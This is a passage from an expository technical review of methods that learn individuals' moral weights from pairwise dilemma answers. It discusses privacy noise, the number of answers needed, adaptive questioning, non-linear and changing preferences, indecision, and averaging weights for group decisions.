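The good results for noise on the likelihood need particular caution. Most of the noisy objectives could not have had a maximum, so the accuracy depends on what the program did in those cases, which the paper does not describe. The comparison at equal ε also favours this method, because its ε protects only one answer. If someone gives 13 answers with ε = 1 for each, the guarantee for the whole set is only ε = 13, which allows the odds to change by a factor of about 440,000. Noise on the average or on each person's weights protects the whole set at ε = 1.

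### Choosing B for privacy

The noise scale is proportional to B, so halving B halves the noise. But a smaller B also distorts the weights. When B is very small, each person's only nonzero weight is on the feature with the steepest slope at zero, so the average mostly reflects how many people had each feature as their steepest.

If a person's answers are separated, as most people's probably are after one session, the ℓ1 norm of their weights always equals B. Reducing B then shrinks the weights and the noise by the same proportion, so the weights are no easier to distinguish from the noise. A smaller B helps when people have answered enough questions for their weights to be finite without the bound. Raising B from 2 to 5 leaves Ann's weights at 0.84 and 0.25 but makes the noise two and a half times as large. For people like her, the best B is just above the ℓ1 norm of their unbounded weights.

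Wang and colleagues found that B around 2 or 3 worked best in a test with ε = 0.1. At that ε, even with 100 voters and a trusted collector, the noise scale is 0.2B per weight, while the ten weights, averaged across voters, have a mean absolute value of at most 0.1B. With so much noise, small differences in accuracy between values of B could easily be due to chance.

Choosing the B that best predicts people's held-out answers can leak information and uses up part of the privacy budget, because the choice depends on those answers. Researchers can avoid this by fixing B in advance or, if the simulation resembles real people closely enough, by tuning it on simulated voters.

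### Private learning from preferences since 2025

The later paper *Optimal Differentially Private Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) studies how to rank a fixed set of items while protecting either a single comparison or all the comparisons one user contributes. It assumes that all users share the same choice probabilities, so their answers can be pooled, and a single comparison has little influence on the pooled result. That assumption is reasonable for finding the most popular item, but it discards the moral disagreement that individual weights are meant to record.

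Researchers have also applied differential privacy to the human comparisons that train language models, as in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026). *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) instead produces artificial comparisons to replace the private ones. Developers can train on the artificial comparisons any number of times without further privacy loss, whereas every new average of moral weights adds to the total ε.

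The model behind the artificial data resembles the one for moral weights. It uses the logit link and a reward that is a weighted sum of features, and it is meant to preserve differences between users. In the paper's experiments, this linear reward performed competitively with a fully fine-tuned reward model based on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. This offers some support for weighted sums as a practical choice under privacy constraints, though GPT-2 is a modest baseline in 2026.

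## How well the weights are recovered from limited answers

An estimate of someone's weights can succeed by being close to the true weights, by predicting the person's choices in new dilemmas, or by leading a group to the decision it would have reached with everyone's true weights. An estimate can do well on one of these and badly on another.

### Weights, predictions and decisions

Ge and colleagues define the first two formally. The weight error is the distance between the estimated and the true weights. The prediction error is the probability that the two sets of weights give different preferred options for a randomly drawn pair.

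Suppose someone's true weights on two features are 1 and 0.2, and the estimates are 3 and 0.3. The overall scale is much too large, and the trade-off is wrong by a factor of two. This person would exchange one unit of feature 1 for five units of feature 2, but the estimates imply ten. Yet if the differences in the two features are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, the two sets of weights favour the same option in 97 per cent of pairs. The share of pairs on which two weight vectors favour different options is then the angle between them divided by 180°, and here the angle is 5.6°.

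The predictions are wrong only when the two features favour different options and the difference in feature 2 is between five and ten times the difference in feature 1. Random pairs seldom fall in that range, but real decisions might. If a hospital's cases all set one unit of feature 1 against seven units of feature 2, every prediction would be wrong.

Whether errors in the estimates change a group decision depends on which voters they affect and how close the vote is. Suppose 14 of 20 voters prefer option A, and the estimates are wrong for three of them and for two of the other six. A still wins, by 13 votes to 7. But if the true vote is 11 to 9 for A, errors for two of the 11 reverse the result, even though the estimates are correct for 90 per cent of the voters.

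With real people, researchers can only compare predictions with answers, which contain random error. If 85 per cent of a person's answers agree with their fixed utilities, even the true weights will predict only about 85 per cent of their new answers. That is about the best possible score for that person, but a higher score would be possible for someone more consistent.

### The 2018 simulation

Noothigattu and colleagues tested their learning step on simulated voters, whose true weights they knew. The main experiment had 20 voters and ten features. For each test decision they drew five options and found the winner twice, once from the voters' true weights and once from weights fitted to the voters' pairwise answers. To find each winner, they generated rankings of the five options from each voter's model and combined them with the Borda count, which gives an option one point for every option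 ranked below it. Accuracy was the share of 100 test decisions in which the two winners matched, averaged over 50 runs.

The winners matched in 84.3 per cent of cases when each voter had answered 30 comparisons, and in 92.4 per cent when each had answered 100. Picking one of the five options at random would match 20 per cent of the time. An appendix reports repeats of the experiment with one setting changed at a time.

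| Setting | 30 comparisons per voter | 100 comparisons per voter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 features, 20 voters, 5 options | 84.3% | 92.4% |
| 40 voters instead of 20 | 89.3% | 94.9% |
| 3 options instead of 5 | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| 20 features instead of 10 | 74.6% | 88.2% |

These figures measure group decisions, not individual weights. Doubling the number of voters cut the share of wrong decisions by about a third, from 15.7 to 10.7 per cent with 30 comparisons, although it does not improve the estimate of any one voter's weights. The reduction is close to the 29 per cent by which the typical error would shrink if independent errors were averaged over twice as many people. With thousands of voters, the group decision could almost always be right even if every individual estimate remained poor, but only if the errors point in different directions. An error that everyone shares, such as a missing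 feature, does not average out.

Recovering the weights takes far more answers. By the usual large-sample formula, one of these simulated voters would have to answer about 1,000 comparisons before the typical error in a weight fell to a tenth of the weight's typical size. Most of the remaining error would be in the overall length of the weight vector, which hardly affects the Borda test because the test uses only rankings. The test also hides the effect of separation, because a voter with separated answers may get enormous weights but still casts only one ranking. Such weights could distort an average with other people's weights, and Noothigattu and colleagues simulated the averaging step only with the true weights.

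They could not run the same test on the Moral Machine data, because nobody knows which option the 1.3 million voters' true preferences would select. They concede that about 14 comparisons per voter may be too few for accurate individual models, but they expect much of the noise to cancel out when they combine the voters' models.

### What randomly drawn questions can teach

Ge and colleagues asked how many answers a learner needs when it has no control over the questions. Their features lie between 0 and 1, and their weights are non-negative and sum to 1. If people never make errors, predicting their choices is fairly easy. To get the prediction error below ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have a number of comparisons proportional to

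(d + ln(1/δ))/ε,

where d is the number of features. Halving the permitted error therefore about doubles the number of questions.

With random errors, no such guarantee holds for every possible source of questions. The proof uses a source that offers only near-ties. If the true gap in utility is 0.01, the probit model gives the better option a 0.504 probability of being chosen, and the person would have to answer the same question more than 40,000 times for the majority answer to have a 95 per cent chance of being right. Ge and colleagues prove a positive result, for both the probit and the logit link, by assuming that the options' features follow a smooth distribution that doesn't pile up near any one value and has thin tails. Moral Machine features are counts and categories, so they do not satisfy this assumption.

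Recovering a person's weights is harder than predicting their answers. Suppose a researcher asks which of two patients should get a kidney, and in every pair one patient would gain more years of life and has also waited longer. If nobody makes errors, a person who cares only about years gained and a person who cares only about waiting time will give identical answers. Any non-negative weights predict those answers perfectly, so the researcher can't tell the two people apart, however many similar questions they ask.

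Random errors can help recover the weights even when one patient is better on both features. Suppose the person chooses the better patient 84 per cent of the time when that patient leads by one unit on each feature, and 93 per cent of the time when the lead is two units on years gained and one on waiting time. Under the probit link, these percentages correspond to weighted differences of 1 and 1.5, so β₁ + β₂ = 1 and 2β₁ + β₂ = 1.5, and both weights are 0.5. A different link would give different weights from the same percentages, and the researcher would have no answers to direct trade-offs between the features to check them against.

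When the model of the errors is right, maximum likelihood has a guarantee. Ge and colleagues extend a result that Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved for the logit link in 2023. Write β̂ for the estimated weights. With probability at least 1 − δ, the root-mean-square error in the utility gaps of the n pairs the person judged is at most

C·√((d + ln(1/δ))/n)

for some constant C. Four times as many answers halve this limit. It is a limit on errors in the gaps (β̂ − β)·v, and it becomes a limit on errors in the weights only if the questions vary in every direction of the feature space. The Moral Machine coding fails that condition because of the total count.

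The theorem also assumes that the log-likelihood has some minimum curvature at every possible gap. The probit link satisfies this only if the gaps are bounded, which a cap on the weights ensures when the features are bounded too. Each answer contributes a curvature of at least 0.37 if no gap exceeds 1, 0.11 if none exceeds 2 and 0.01 if none exceeds 3. So the guarantee is much weaker for people with large weights, whose answers are nearly all predictable and so contain little information.

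### More answers on fewer features

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019), a study of food donations, came closer to these conditions. The researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that decides which organisation, such as a food pantry, receives each incoming donation. The voters were donors, recipients, volunteer drivers and staff. According to Noothigattu and colleagues, some of whom worked on the study, many voters answered as many as 100 comparisons, and the fitted models predicted comparisons with roughly 90 per cent accuracy.

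*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), which reuses the data, describes 19 participants with 45 answers each, so it is unclear how many answers the 90 per cent figure is based on. The data have seven features, including the size of the recipient organisation, poverty and distance. Even 45 answers per participant is more than six per feature, compared with about 0.6 per independent feature for a Moral Machine visitor. The participants also knew the problem from their own work.

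By the rough thresholds for separation given earlier, with seven features, someone who is 85 per cent consistent needs to give about 29 answers for their weights to be finite, and someone who is 94 per cent consistent needs to give about 70. So 45 answers should usually be enough for the first person but not the second. The easier a voter's choices are to predict, the more likely their weights are to need a cap. The kidney-allocation data in the same 2026 paper should avoid this problem for most people, because they include about 400 answers per respondent on only five features.

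### Borrowing from other people's answers

Few people will answer 400 moral dilemmas. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) compensated for short sessions by using everyone's answers to help estimate each person's weights. They replaced the 20 character types and the other scenario factors with 18 abstract features, such as "old" or "doctor", that several characters can share. They used the logit link and assumed that the weights of the people in a group, such as a country, follow a multivariate normal distribution. They estimated the group's mean and covariance along with each person's weights, which makes the model hierarchical.

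The covariance lets an answer about one feature inform the estimated weight on another. If people in the group who weight infants highly also tend to weight pregnant women highly, then a person's answers about infants help estimate their weight on pregnant women, even if they answered no questions about pregnancy.

Kim and colleagues used data from 10,000 Moral Machine users who had finished a session. They fitted the hierarchical model to the first eight answers of between 4 and 128 people at a time, then predicted each person's other five answers. One comparison model fitted each person separately, so its accuracy did not change with the number of people. Two others gave everyone the same weights. The hierarchical model became steadily more accurate as the group grew. It was more accurate than separate fitting and shared weights, by an amount that depended on the size of the group.

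Kim and colleagues also compared the model's predictions with how long 1,727 American users took to answer. People were slower when the predicted probability of choosing either option was close to one half. They had not used response times to fit the model, so this is some independent evidence that the estimated gap in value between two options tracks how hard people find the dilemma. They suggest using response times in the fitting as well, because a quick answer may indicate a large gap.

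Pooling can make estimates worse for people who differ from their group. Suppose that weights on a feature have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4 in the group, and that one person's ten answers about it give an estimate with a standard error of 0.4. The pooled estimate is then halfway between the group mean and the estimate from the person's answers, because the two are equally informative. For someone whose true weight is −0.2, the pooled estimate is typically +0.3, which reverses the direction of their preference. Pooling reduces the typical error across the group from 0.4 to 0.28, but raises it to 0.54 for this person. They would have to answer more than 40 questions about the feature before the typical pooled estimate had the right sign.

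Whether pooling is acceptable depends on what the weights are for. It is clearly better than fitting 14 answers alone for predicting a random visitor's answers. But if the weights are meant to represent people in a vote, pooling moves dissenters towards the majority before the vote, and it misrepresents people with unusual views and short sessions the most. Pooling also invalidates the privacy calculation in the previous section, which assumed that one person's answers change only that person's weights.

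### Choosing better questions

A researcher can also learn more from each answer by asking better questions. In the earlier example, the gap between Ann's two weights was estimated from her twenty answers as 0.588, with a standard error of 0.60. None of those questions set one feature against the other. If all twenty had asked her to choose between one unit of feature 1 and one unit of feature 2, the standard error would have been about 0.30. With the original design, the researcher would need around 80 answers to match that. However, the size of either weight alone can't be estimated from the direct questions, so the best questions depend on what the researcher wants to know.

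Adaptive questioning, or active learning, chooses each question based on the previous answers. For people who never make errors, Ge and colleagues describe a method that works like a binary search. Each question splits the region of weights not yet ruled out roughly in half. The method needs a number of questions proportional to d·ln(√d/ε) to bring the estimate within a distance ε of the true weights. For d = 22 features and ε = 0.1, that is roughly 100 questions if every split is exact.

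Errors in people's answers are a much greater problem, because a question that splits the remaining region in half tends to leave the person nearly indifferent. Ge and colleagues ask each question many times and take the majority answer. If the vote is too close to call, the true weights must lie near the dividing line, and the method moves on to the next dimension. The number of questions grows only polynomially with d and 1/ε, which computer scientists call efficient. But in the same example with a probit link, the formula in the proof requires more than 150,000 repetitions of a single question for 95 per cent confidence in its answer. A real person would also remember the question and repeat their answer, so the errors would not be independent.

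Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested more practical methods on simulated people, who answered between 5 and 50 comparisons. Most of these people had linear utilities with 3 to 15 features. One adaptive method chose the pair between which the person would be closest to indifferent, according to the current estimate. A Bayesian method chose the pair expected to be most informative about the person's preferences. The baseline chose pairs at random. All three then fitted a linear classifier instead of a probit model, and Keswani and colleagues scored it on 1,000 new comparisons and on the distance between the estimated and true weights after normalisation.

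When preferences were linear and stable, both adaptive methods were more accurate than random questions. The Bayesian method kept its advantage when normal noise was added to the difference in utility, which is the error the probit model assumes. Even with a lot of this noise, it became more accurate than random questions after about 20 comparisons. The other adaptive method lost most of its advantage as the noise grew.

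Adaptive questions stopped helping when the simulated person's weights varied widely from one question to the next. The noise then grows with the difference between the options, so a more extreme contrast doesn't produce a more reliable answer. The benefit also shrank when the person used a feature that the researcher had not recorded, or followed if-then rules that no weighted sum could reproduce. Questions chosen to distinguish between two linear models may provide little information about how such a person decides, because neither model describes them.

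Adaptive questions hurt the estimates most when a person changed their mind partway through. With five features, the Bayesian method usually recovered and overtook random questions within 10 to 20 further comparisons. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons, both adaptive methods were often no better than random questions and sometimes worse. They had chosen their questions using answers that no longer reflected the person's preferences, while random questions still covered every feature.

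Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring people's earliest answers, or giving them less weight, if their views are known to be unsettled at first. Where data from previous participants exist, they also propose testing whether adaptive questions work better than a fixed set that was informative about those participants. Researchers who use adaptive questions should test the predictions on a separate set of randomly chosen questions, because adaptive questions concentrate on close calls and accuracy on them would understate how well the weights predict ordinary choices. All the evidence in this study comes from simulated people, so it does not show how often real participants change their minds or use rules that a weighted sum cannot express.

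## When people do not weigh features as the model assumes

Real participants often depart from a fixed weighted sum. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Ten applied a threshold to some feature or transformed it in another non-linear way. Four changed their opinions during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgements. Twenty interviews are too few to show how common these behaviours are, but each behaviour breaks an assumption of the probit model and distorts the estimated weights in a different way.

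### Strict priority rules

Suppose Carol always gives the kidney to the patient with more dependants, no matter how many more decades of life the other patient would gain. She considers the decades gained only when the numbers of dependants are equal, and she never makes an error.

A weighted sum can still reproduce all her answers, as long as one extra dependant adds more to the sum than the largest difference in life gained in the survey. Her answers are therefore separated, and the absolute values of her capped weights always sum to B. The trade-off between the two weights is also an artefact. In one of her answers, the patients have equally many dependants and she picks the one who gains one more decade of life. In another, she picks a patient with one more dependant over a patient who gains two more decades. The difference vectors are (0, 1) and (1, −2), and the capped probit weights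 are as follows.

| B | Weight per dependant | Weight per decade | Decades that make up for one dependant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | no number |
| 2 | 1.74 | 0.26 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 3.19 | 0.81 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 7.60 | 2.40 | 3.2 |

As B grows, the last column approaches 3, the trade-off with the largest margin. Only B = 1 gives the right description, and it does so by wrongly implying that Carol doesn't care about life gained. At B = 10, if one patient has an extra dependant and the other would gain four more decades of life, the model assigns a 98 per cent probability to Carol choosing the second patient, whom she would never choose.

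More questions of the same kind would not solve the problem. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) described kidney patients by four features with three levels each, so two patients could differ by at most two steps on any feature. If someone with a strict order of priorities answered every such question, the largest-margin weights would be in the ratio 27 : 9 : 3 : 1, because a one-step advantage on any feature must outweigh two-step disadvantages on all the lower-ranked features together. If the survey allowed differences of five steps, the same person's ratios would be 216 : 36 : 6 : 1. The ratios depend only on the order of the priorities and the largest difference the questions allow.

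The linear model predicts every choice correctly within that range, which is good enough if the weights will only be used on similar cases. But this doesn't justify reading the weights as rates at which the person would accept a trade, and nothing in a linear model would show that the person would refuse.

### Thresholds, and models that transform the features first

Other people care whether a patient has any dependants but not how many. Suppose that the first dependant adds 1 to such a person's utility and a second adds nothing. A researcher asks equal numbers of questions comparing none with one, one with two, and none with two, with all other features equal. With enough answers, the probit model gives a weight of about 0.48 per dependant. This is less than half the value of the first dependant, and it leads the model to predict that the person will choose a patient with two dependants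 over a patient with one 68 per cent of the time, when the person is indifferent between them. The weight also depends on the mix of questions. If most questions compared one dependant with two, the weight would be close to zero.

A researcher who suspected the threshold could replace the count with a yes-or-no feature. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that learns such transformations from the answers. The model first converts each feature into a score, using a curve fitted to the respondent, and then compares the patients' scores, for example by adding them up and applying a logistic link. The curve for one feature can also depend on the value of another. If every curve is a straight line and the link is Φ, the result is the linear probit model.

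Cousins and colleagues tested the method by fitting a separate model to each of 55 participants from the kidney surveys by Boerstler and colleagues. They also simulated five decision-makers who used thresholds, diminishing returns and tallies of points, based on what people had said in the interviews. The table shows the average share of held-out choices that each model predicted correctly.

| Model | First survey | Second survey | Simulated heuristics |
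|---|---|---|---|
| Linear logistic classifier | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Two-stage model, logistic link | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

For the real participants, the two-stage model was hardly more accurate than the linear one, and the differences were small compared with the variation between people. This is good evidence that a linear model can predict ordinary choices well enough. Cousins and colleagues accept that accurate prediction may be enough for uses such as recommender systems.

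They argue for using the two-stage model in medicine because it shows patterns that a linear model hides. For one participant, it predicted 78 per cent of the choices and the logistic classifier 76 per cent. Both models identified dependants and alcohol as the most important features. But only the two-stage model showed that having one dependant instead of none mattered far more to this person than having two instead of one, and that life gained mattered only for patients without dependants. Anyone can inspect the linear weights, but they can't show a threshold because the linear model averages over it.

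Adding interactions to the linear model would help with the second of these patterns. An interaction is an extra feature formed by multiplying two others, which lets the importance of one depend on the other. But 22 features have 231 pairwise interactions, far too many to estimate from one Moral Machine session. To make estimation manageable, Cousins and colleagues let only one feature affect the curves of the others and required every curve to move in only one direction. Their participants had also answered hundreds of questions about four or five features.

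### Weights that change over time

Suppose Erin compares a unit of feature 1 with a unit of feature 2 in twenty dilemmas. She favours feature 1 in nine of the first ten, then changes her mind and favours it in only one of the last ten. Fitting the model to each half separately gives utility gaps of 1.28 and −1.28, but fitting it to all twenty choices gives a gap of zero. That is also the estimate for someone who tossed a coin every time, so the combined fit makes Erin look indifferent, although she had a clear preference both before and after she changed her mind.

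To find out how often real answers change, Boerstler and colleagues gave people up to ten sessions of 60 kidney dilemmas over two weeks. Six dilemmas appeared in every session, with the patients and features reordered. The results cover 19 people in the first survey and 52 in the second who answered at least 300 questions. When almost everyone agreed on the right patient, individuals gave the same answer at least 99 per cent of the time. On the controversial dilemmas, about 10 to 18 per cent of answers differed from the person's usual one. Slips don't seem to be the cause, because participants in the second survey had to confirm each choice and went back in less than 2 per cent of cases.

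The probit model predicts that people will sometimes change their answers to close calls, so changed answers alone are not evidence against it. Under the model, a person who picks the same patient 86 per cent of the time has a utility gap of 1.08 between the patients in that dilemma. As the model predicts, answers to the controversial dilemmas in the second survey were less stable when a person's fitted weights gave the two patients closer utilities.

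Changing weights should also make models fitted to different sessions disagree, but fitting each model to only 60 answers causes disagreement too. Boerstler and colleagues therefore simulated participants who followed a strict priority rule without error. Logistic models fitted to different sessions of these simulated answers agreed on only about 90 per cent of all possible dilemmas. For the real participants, the average was 85 per cent in the first survey and 83 per cent in the second. So most of the apparent change between sessions could be estimation error. The rest could be random error in the answers of people whose weights stayed fixed, since the simulated participants made no such errors.

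A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (AAAI 2026), gives better evidence that some people's weights really change. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues recruited 1,410 people and analysed the 404 who completed at least three of five sessions and passed the attention checks. Each session again had 60 kidney dilemmas, now with eight features, and six dilemmas appeared twice in every session. On average, 6 to 20 per cent of a person's answers to a repeated dilemma differed from their usual choice. The rate was lowest where nearly every feature favoured the same patient. These rates understate how inconsistent people were, because the usual choice is whichever patient the person picked more often. Someone who answered the same dilemma six to ten times by tossing a coin would, on average, differ from their usual choice only 34 to 38 per cent of the time.

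The models fitted to two sessions also agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (correlation −0.12). Random error around fixed weights wouldn't produce that pattern, because it would be just as large after a day as after a week. But the correlation is weak, and the study lasted only two weeks.

Keswani and colleagues then divided the participants at the median on two measures, the stability of their repeated answers and the agreement between their session models. A neural network trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both. Some of that difference is inevitable, since no model can predict random answers. The more informative result is that, for the unstable group, models trained on the first, third or fourth session made more errors the further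 ahead they had to predict.

The obvious remedy, collecting answers repeatedly and giving recent ones more weight, works if people are getting closer to a considered view. Keswani and colleagues point out at least two explanations for why participants with stable answers relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make the later weights better, or they may have grown tired, and then the earlier weights would be the ones to use. The choices look the same either way, so a researcher would have to ask people why their answers changed.

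### Noise that varies between pairs

The probit model assumes that random error has the same spread in every dilemma. Suppose a person cares equally about two features, with a weight of 1 on each. The survey varies feature 1 in simple dilemmas, where the noise in the utility difference has a standard deviation of 1, and feature 2 in complicated ones, where it has a standard deviation of 2. The estimated weights approach 1 and 0.5, so the person seems to care half as much about feature 2 only because the survey varied it in harder dilemmas.

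Noise can also grow with the difference between the options. If a person's weights fluctuate from one question to the next around an average β, with a normal distribution and covariance matrix Σ, the choice probability is

Φ(β·v/√(1 + vᵀΣv)).

If there is one feature, and this person's weight on it has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, they pick the better option 76 per cent of the time when the options differ by one unit and 84 per cent of the time when they differ by five. Larger differences hardly raise the figure. The ordinary probit model would estimate a weight of 0.71 from one-unit questions and 0.20 from five-unit questions.

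The evidence on how much the noise varies is indirect. In the 2026 study, answers were less stable for people whose fitted models used many features and for those who took longer to answer, even after Keswani and colleagues accounted for the size of the fitted utility gap. If the noise were equal and the gaps were known exactly, these variables would not predict stability once the gaps were accounted for. But the gaps were estimates, so errors in them could also produce this pattern. Boerstler and colleagues found no clear effect of the number of features that differed. One dilemma in which the patients differed on all five features got the same answer 99 per cent of the time, while three others like it got the same answer 86 to 88 per cent of the time.

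A researcher can let the spread of the noise depend on the type of dilemma. This works only if the same features vary in both the easy and the hard dilemmas, since otherwise a small weight can't be told apart from large noise. It also requires more answers, and it doesn't show whether the extra noise comes from confusion or from values that fluctuate.

### Forced choices without a definite preference

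*Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan et al., 2020) describes two potential kidney recipients who are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. When participants had to choose, they overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker. When they could ask for a coin flip, most did. If someone forced to choose picks the lighter drinker 19 times in 20, the probit model gives a utility gap of 1.64, which would normally indicate a strong preference. But the person may think one drink is far too trivial to decide who gets a kidney, and use it only because they have to choose.

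McElfresh and colleagues tested whether undecided people choose at random. They gave 15 kidney questions to 62 people who could choose a coin flip and to 60 who could not. In the group without a coin flip, 83 per cent of the votes went to the more popular patient in each pair. In the other group, 275 of the 930 answers were coin flips. The more popular patient's share in that group is 89 per cent if the coin flips are left out and 77 per cent if they are split equally between the two patients, so neither method matches the forced votes. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71 per cent of the undecided answers would have gone to the more popular patient under a forced choice.

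This partly justifies forced-choice questions, because undecided people do lean one way and a forced answer records the lean. But we can't tell from a forced answer whether the person has a slight lean they would not want to act on or a preference they would defend.

In a second study, McElfresh and colleagues gave 40 comparisons each to two groups of 132 people and fitted five models of indecision. Each model scores "undecided" as well as the two patients, and the person gives the answer with the highest score after random error is included. In one model, people are undecided when the patients' utilities are close. In another, they are undecided when both patients have high utility, and in a third, when neither patient is better on every feature. No model fitted everyone. Of the 106 people who used the coin flip at least once, the close-utility model best described 27 per cent, the high-utility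 model 21 per cent, and the standard logit model 5 per cent.

Two of the indecision models also predicted forced answers better than logit did, with a median probability of about 0.63 per held-out answer, compared with 0.58 for logit. That gain may come from McElfresh and colleagues' decision to limit the weights to between −1 and 1. In a standard logit model, the patients' scores differ by the utility gap. In the two successful models, they differ by twice that gap, so these models can make more confident predictions under the same limit. The three indecision models without this doubling did no better than logit on forced answers.

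Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, explain why a single utility gap can't describe indecision. In their model a person has several priorities, such as saving as many people as possible and protecting family, and adds up the evidence for each option separately. Suppose the evidence is 0.45 for one option and 0.40 for the other in one dilemma, and 0.05 and 0 in another. The gap is 0.05 both times, so the probit model predicts the same choice probability. But the first dilemma is a painful conflict, like choosing between one's mother and a thousand strangers, while in the second almost nothing is at stake. Flanigan and Si prove that probit and logit models are the special case in which people never experience either kind of indecision and what a person wants in one case never depends on the decisions in others.

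Flanigan and Si coded the transcripts of the 20 kidney interviews and found signs of indecision in 18. One participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

They also simulated how forcing undecided people to answer affects the estimated weights. Their simulated people had five weights that summed to 1. When undecided, they either tossed a coin, followed the most heavily weighted feature that settled the question, or picked the patient most like themselves. A standard logit learner's weights were then wrong by 14 to 24 per cent of the largest possible error. The decisions based on those weights were much less affected, losing on average only 0.5 to 2.6 per cent of the available utility. This is the strongest support in these studies for using a simple model despite its faults. However, the loss in the worst single decision was between 17 and 39 per cent.

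The alternative is to let people answer "undecided". The probit model can allow for this with a threshold c. If the utility gap is g = β·v, the person chooses the first option with probability Φ(g − c), chooses the second with probability Φ(−g − c), and is undecided the rest of the time. With g = 0.3 and c = 0.5, the probabilities are 0.42, 0.21 and 0.37. An undecided answer can also help with separation. If c is fixed in advance, an undecided answer is almost impossible when the gap is very large, so observing one stops the weights from growing without limit in any direction that would widen the gap. If the researcher also has to estimate c, the weights and c can grow together and the problem may return.

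In Flanigan and Si's simulations, undecided answers also made learning faster. In one setting, a learner that used them brought the total error in the weights below 0.05 after about 25 questions. With forced answers that followed the logit model perfectly, the error was still 0.16 after 100. Having people say why they were undecided made little difference. The forced method did better only when people were undecided about most questions. These results assume that people report their indecision accurately, and Flanigan and Si warn that real participants might answer "undecided" to avoid effort. The learner also chose its questions, and the gain might be smaller with random ones.

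Even a perfect model of indecision doesn't settle what to do when a person is undecided, because someone still has to get the kidney. When *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) offered language models a coin flip in similar dilemmas, they chose it much less often than people did, so their answers seem to hide this problem. Rewording the option, for instance as "Both patients deserve the kidney", made little difference.

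### Priorities about many decisions at once

Some moral views concern the overall pattern of decisions. For example, someone may want a hospital to give kidneys to rich and poor patients in fair proportion. Whether the next kidney should go to a poor patient then depends on who got the others, and a survey that presents one pair of patients at a time omits that information.

Flanigan and Si illustrate this with two goods and two recipients, a and b. An egalitarian wants each recipient to get one. If asked only about the first good, this person would give it to a if b were getting the second, and to b if a were. If they consider both possibilities equally, the reasons cancel and egalitarianism has no effect on the answer. Now suppose that a is a relative, and the person puts a weight of 0.9 on equality and 0.1 on family. Family alone then decides every answer, so no number of single comparisons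 would reveal the weight on equality, and the fitted rule gives both goods to a. If perfect equality and full favouritism each score 1, that rule scores 0.10 under the person's own weights, while giving one good to each recipient scores 0.95.

When the reasons don't cancel exactly, the answers can be misleading. Suppose the person wants a to receive 55 per cent of the goods and b 45 per cent, and measures unfairness by adding up the squared deviations from these shares. The fairest split of the two goods is one each. But giving the first good to a rather than b reduces unfairness by 0.6 if the second goes to b, while giving it to b rather than a reduces unfairness by only 0.4 if the second goes to a. So the person leans towards a in both questions, and the fitted rule again gives everything to a.

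These results depend on how people imagine the decisions they are not asked about. Flanigan and Si assume that people consider every possible pattern of other decisions in a balanced way. A real participant might instead remember their earlier answers and make later choices that balance them. The probit model would treat that as inconsistency and shrink the estimated weights.

A linear model can handle part of the problem if each question states what has already happened, such as how many kidneys each group received this year, because that running total can then be a feature. Flanigan and Si propose asking people to describe their priorities first, then using comparisons to estimate how much each one matters. They have not yet tested this, and it requires someone to turn a phrase such as "fair proportion" into a formula. Where the reasons cancel completely, the weight still could not be estimated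 from comparisons of single cases, so people would have to compare whole rules or long lists of decisions.

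## Combining many people's weights into one decision rule

A self-driving car that can't avoid a crash has a fraction of a second to choose, too little time to consult 1.3 million fitted models. Noothigattu and colleagues therefore did most of the work in advance by averaging everyone's weight vectors:

β̄ = (β₁ + β₂ + … + β_N)/N,

where βᵢ now stands for the whole weight vector of person i. When a dilemma arises, the program computes β̄·x for each available option x and picks the highest score. Since β̄·x is the mean of everyone's fixed utilities for x, this rule chooses the option with the highest average utility. Noothigattu and colleagues meant it only for cases in which every technical way out has failed and the law doesn't settle the matter.

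### What the averaging result shows

Ideally, the single weight vector would reproduce the mix of rankings we would get by repeatedly drawing a person at random and letting their fitted model rank the options, with random error included. This mix, called the mean profile, counts each person equally, as a vote would. Noothigattu and colleagues saw no straightforward way to find the weight vector whose rankings come closest to the mean profile, so they matched utilities instead.

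The average of N people's random utilities for an option x is normally distributed, with mean β̄·x and variance 1/(2N). A single probit model with weights b gives x a utility with mean b·x and variance ½. The paper measures the mismatch by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it equals

(b·x − β̄·x)² + a term that doesn't depend on b,

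so b = β̄ is the best choice for every option at once.

This result concerns the utility of one option at a time. It doesn't guarantee that the averaged model picks the right winner, because the average depends on how strongly people prefer an option as well as how many prefer it, while a vote counts only the number of people. Suppose two people each prefer option a to option b with a utility gap of 1, and a third prefers b with a gap of 3. The average gap is one third in favour of b, so the averaged model chooses b. In the mean profile, however, a wins with (0.841 + 0.841 + 0.001)/3 of the votes, or 56 per cent.

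### Why the voting rule stops mattering

Voting rules often pick different winners from the same rankings. Plurality picks the option that the most people rank first, Copeland's rule picks the one that wins the most head-to-head contests, and the Borda count picks the one with the most points, which are based on rank. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that under a single averaged model, all three pick the option with the highest average utility, possibly in a tie. The same holds for any rule that treats the options alike and never harms an option because someone ranks it higher.

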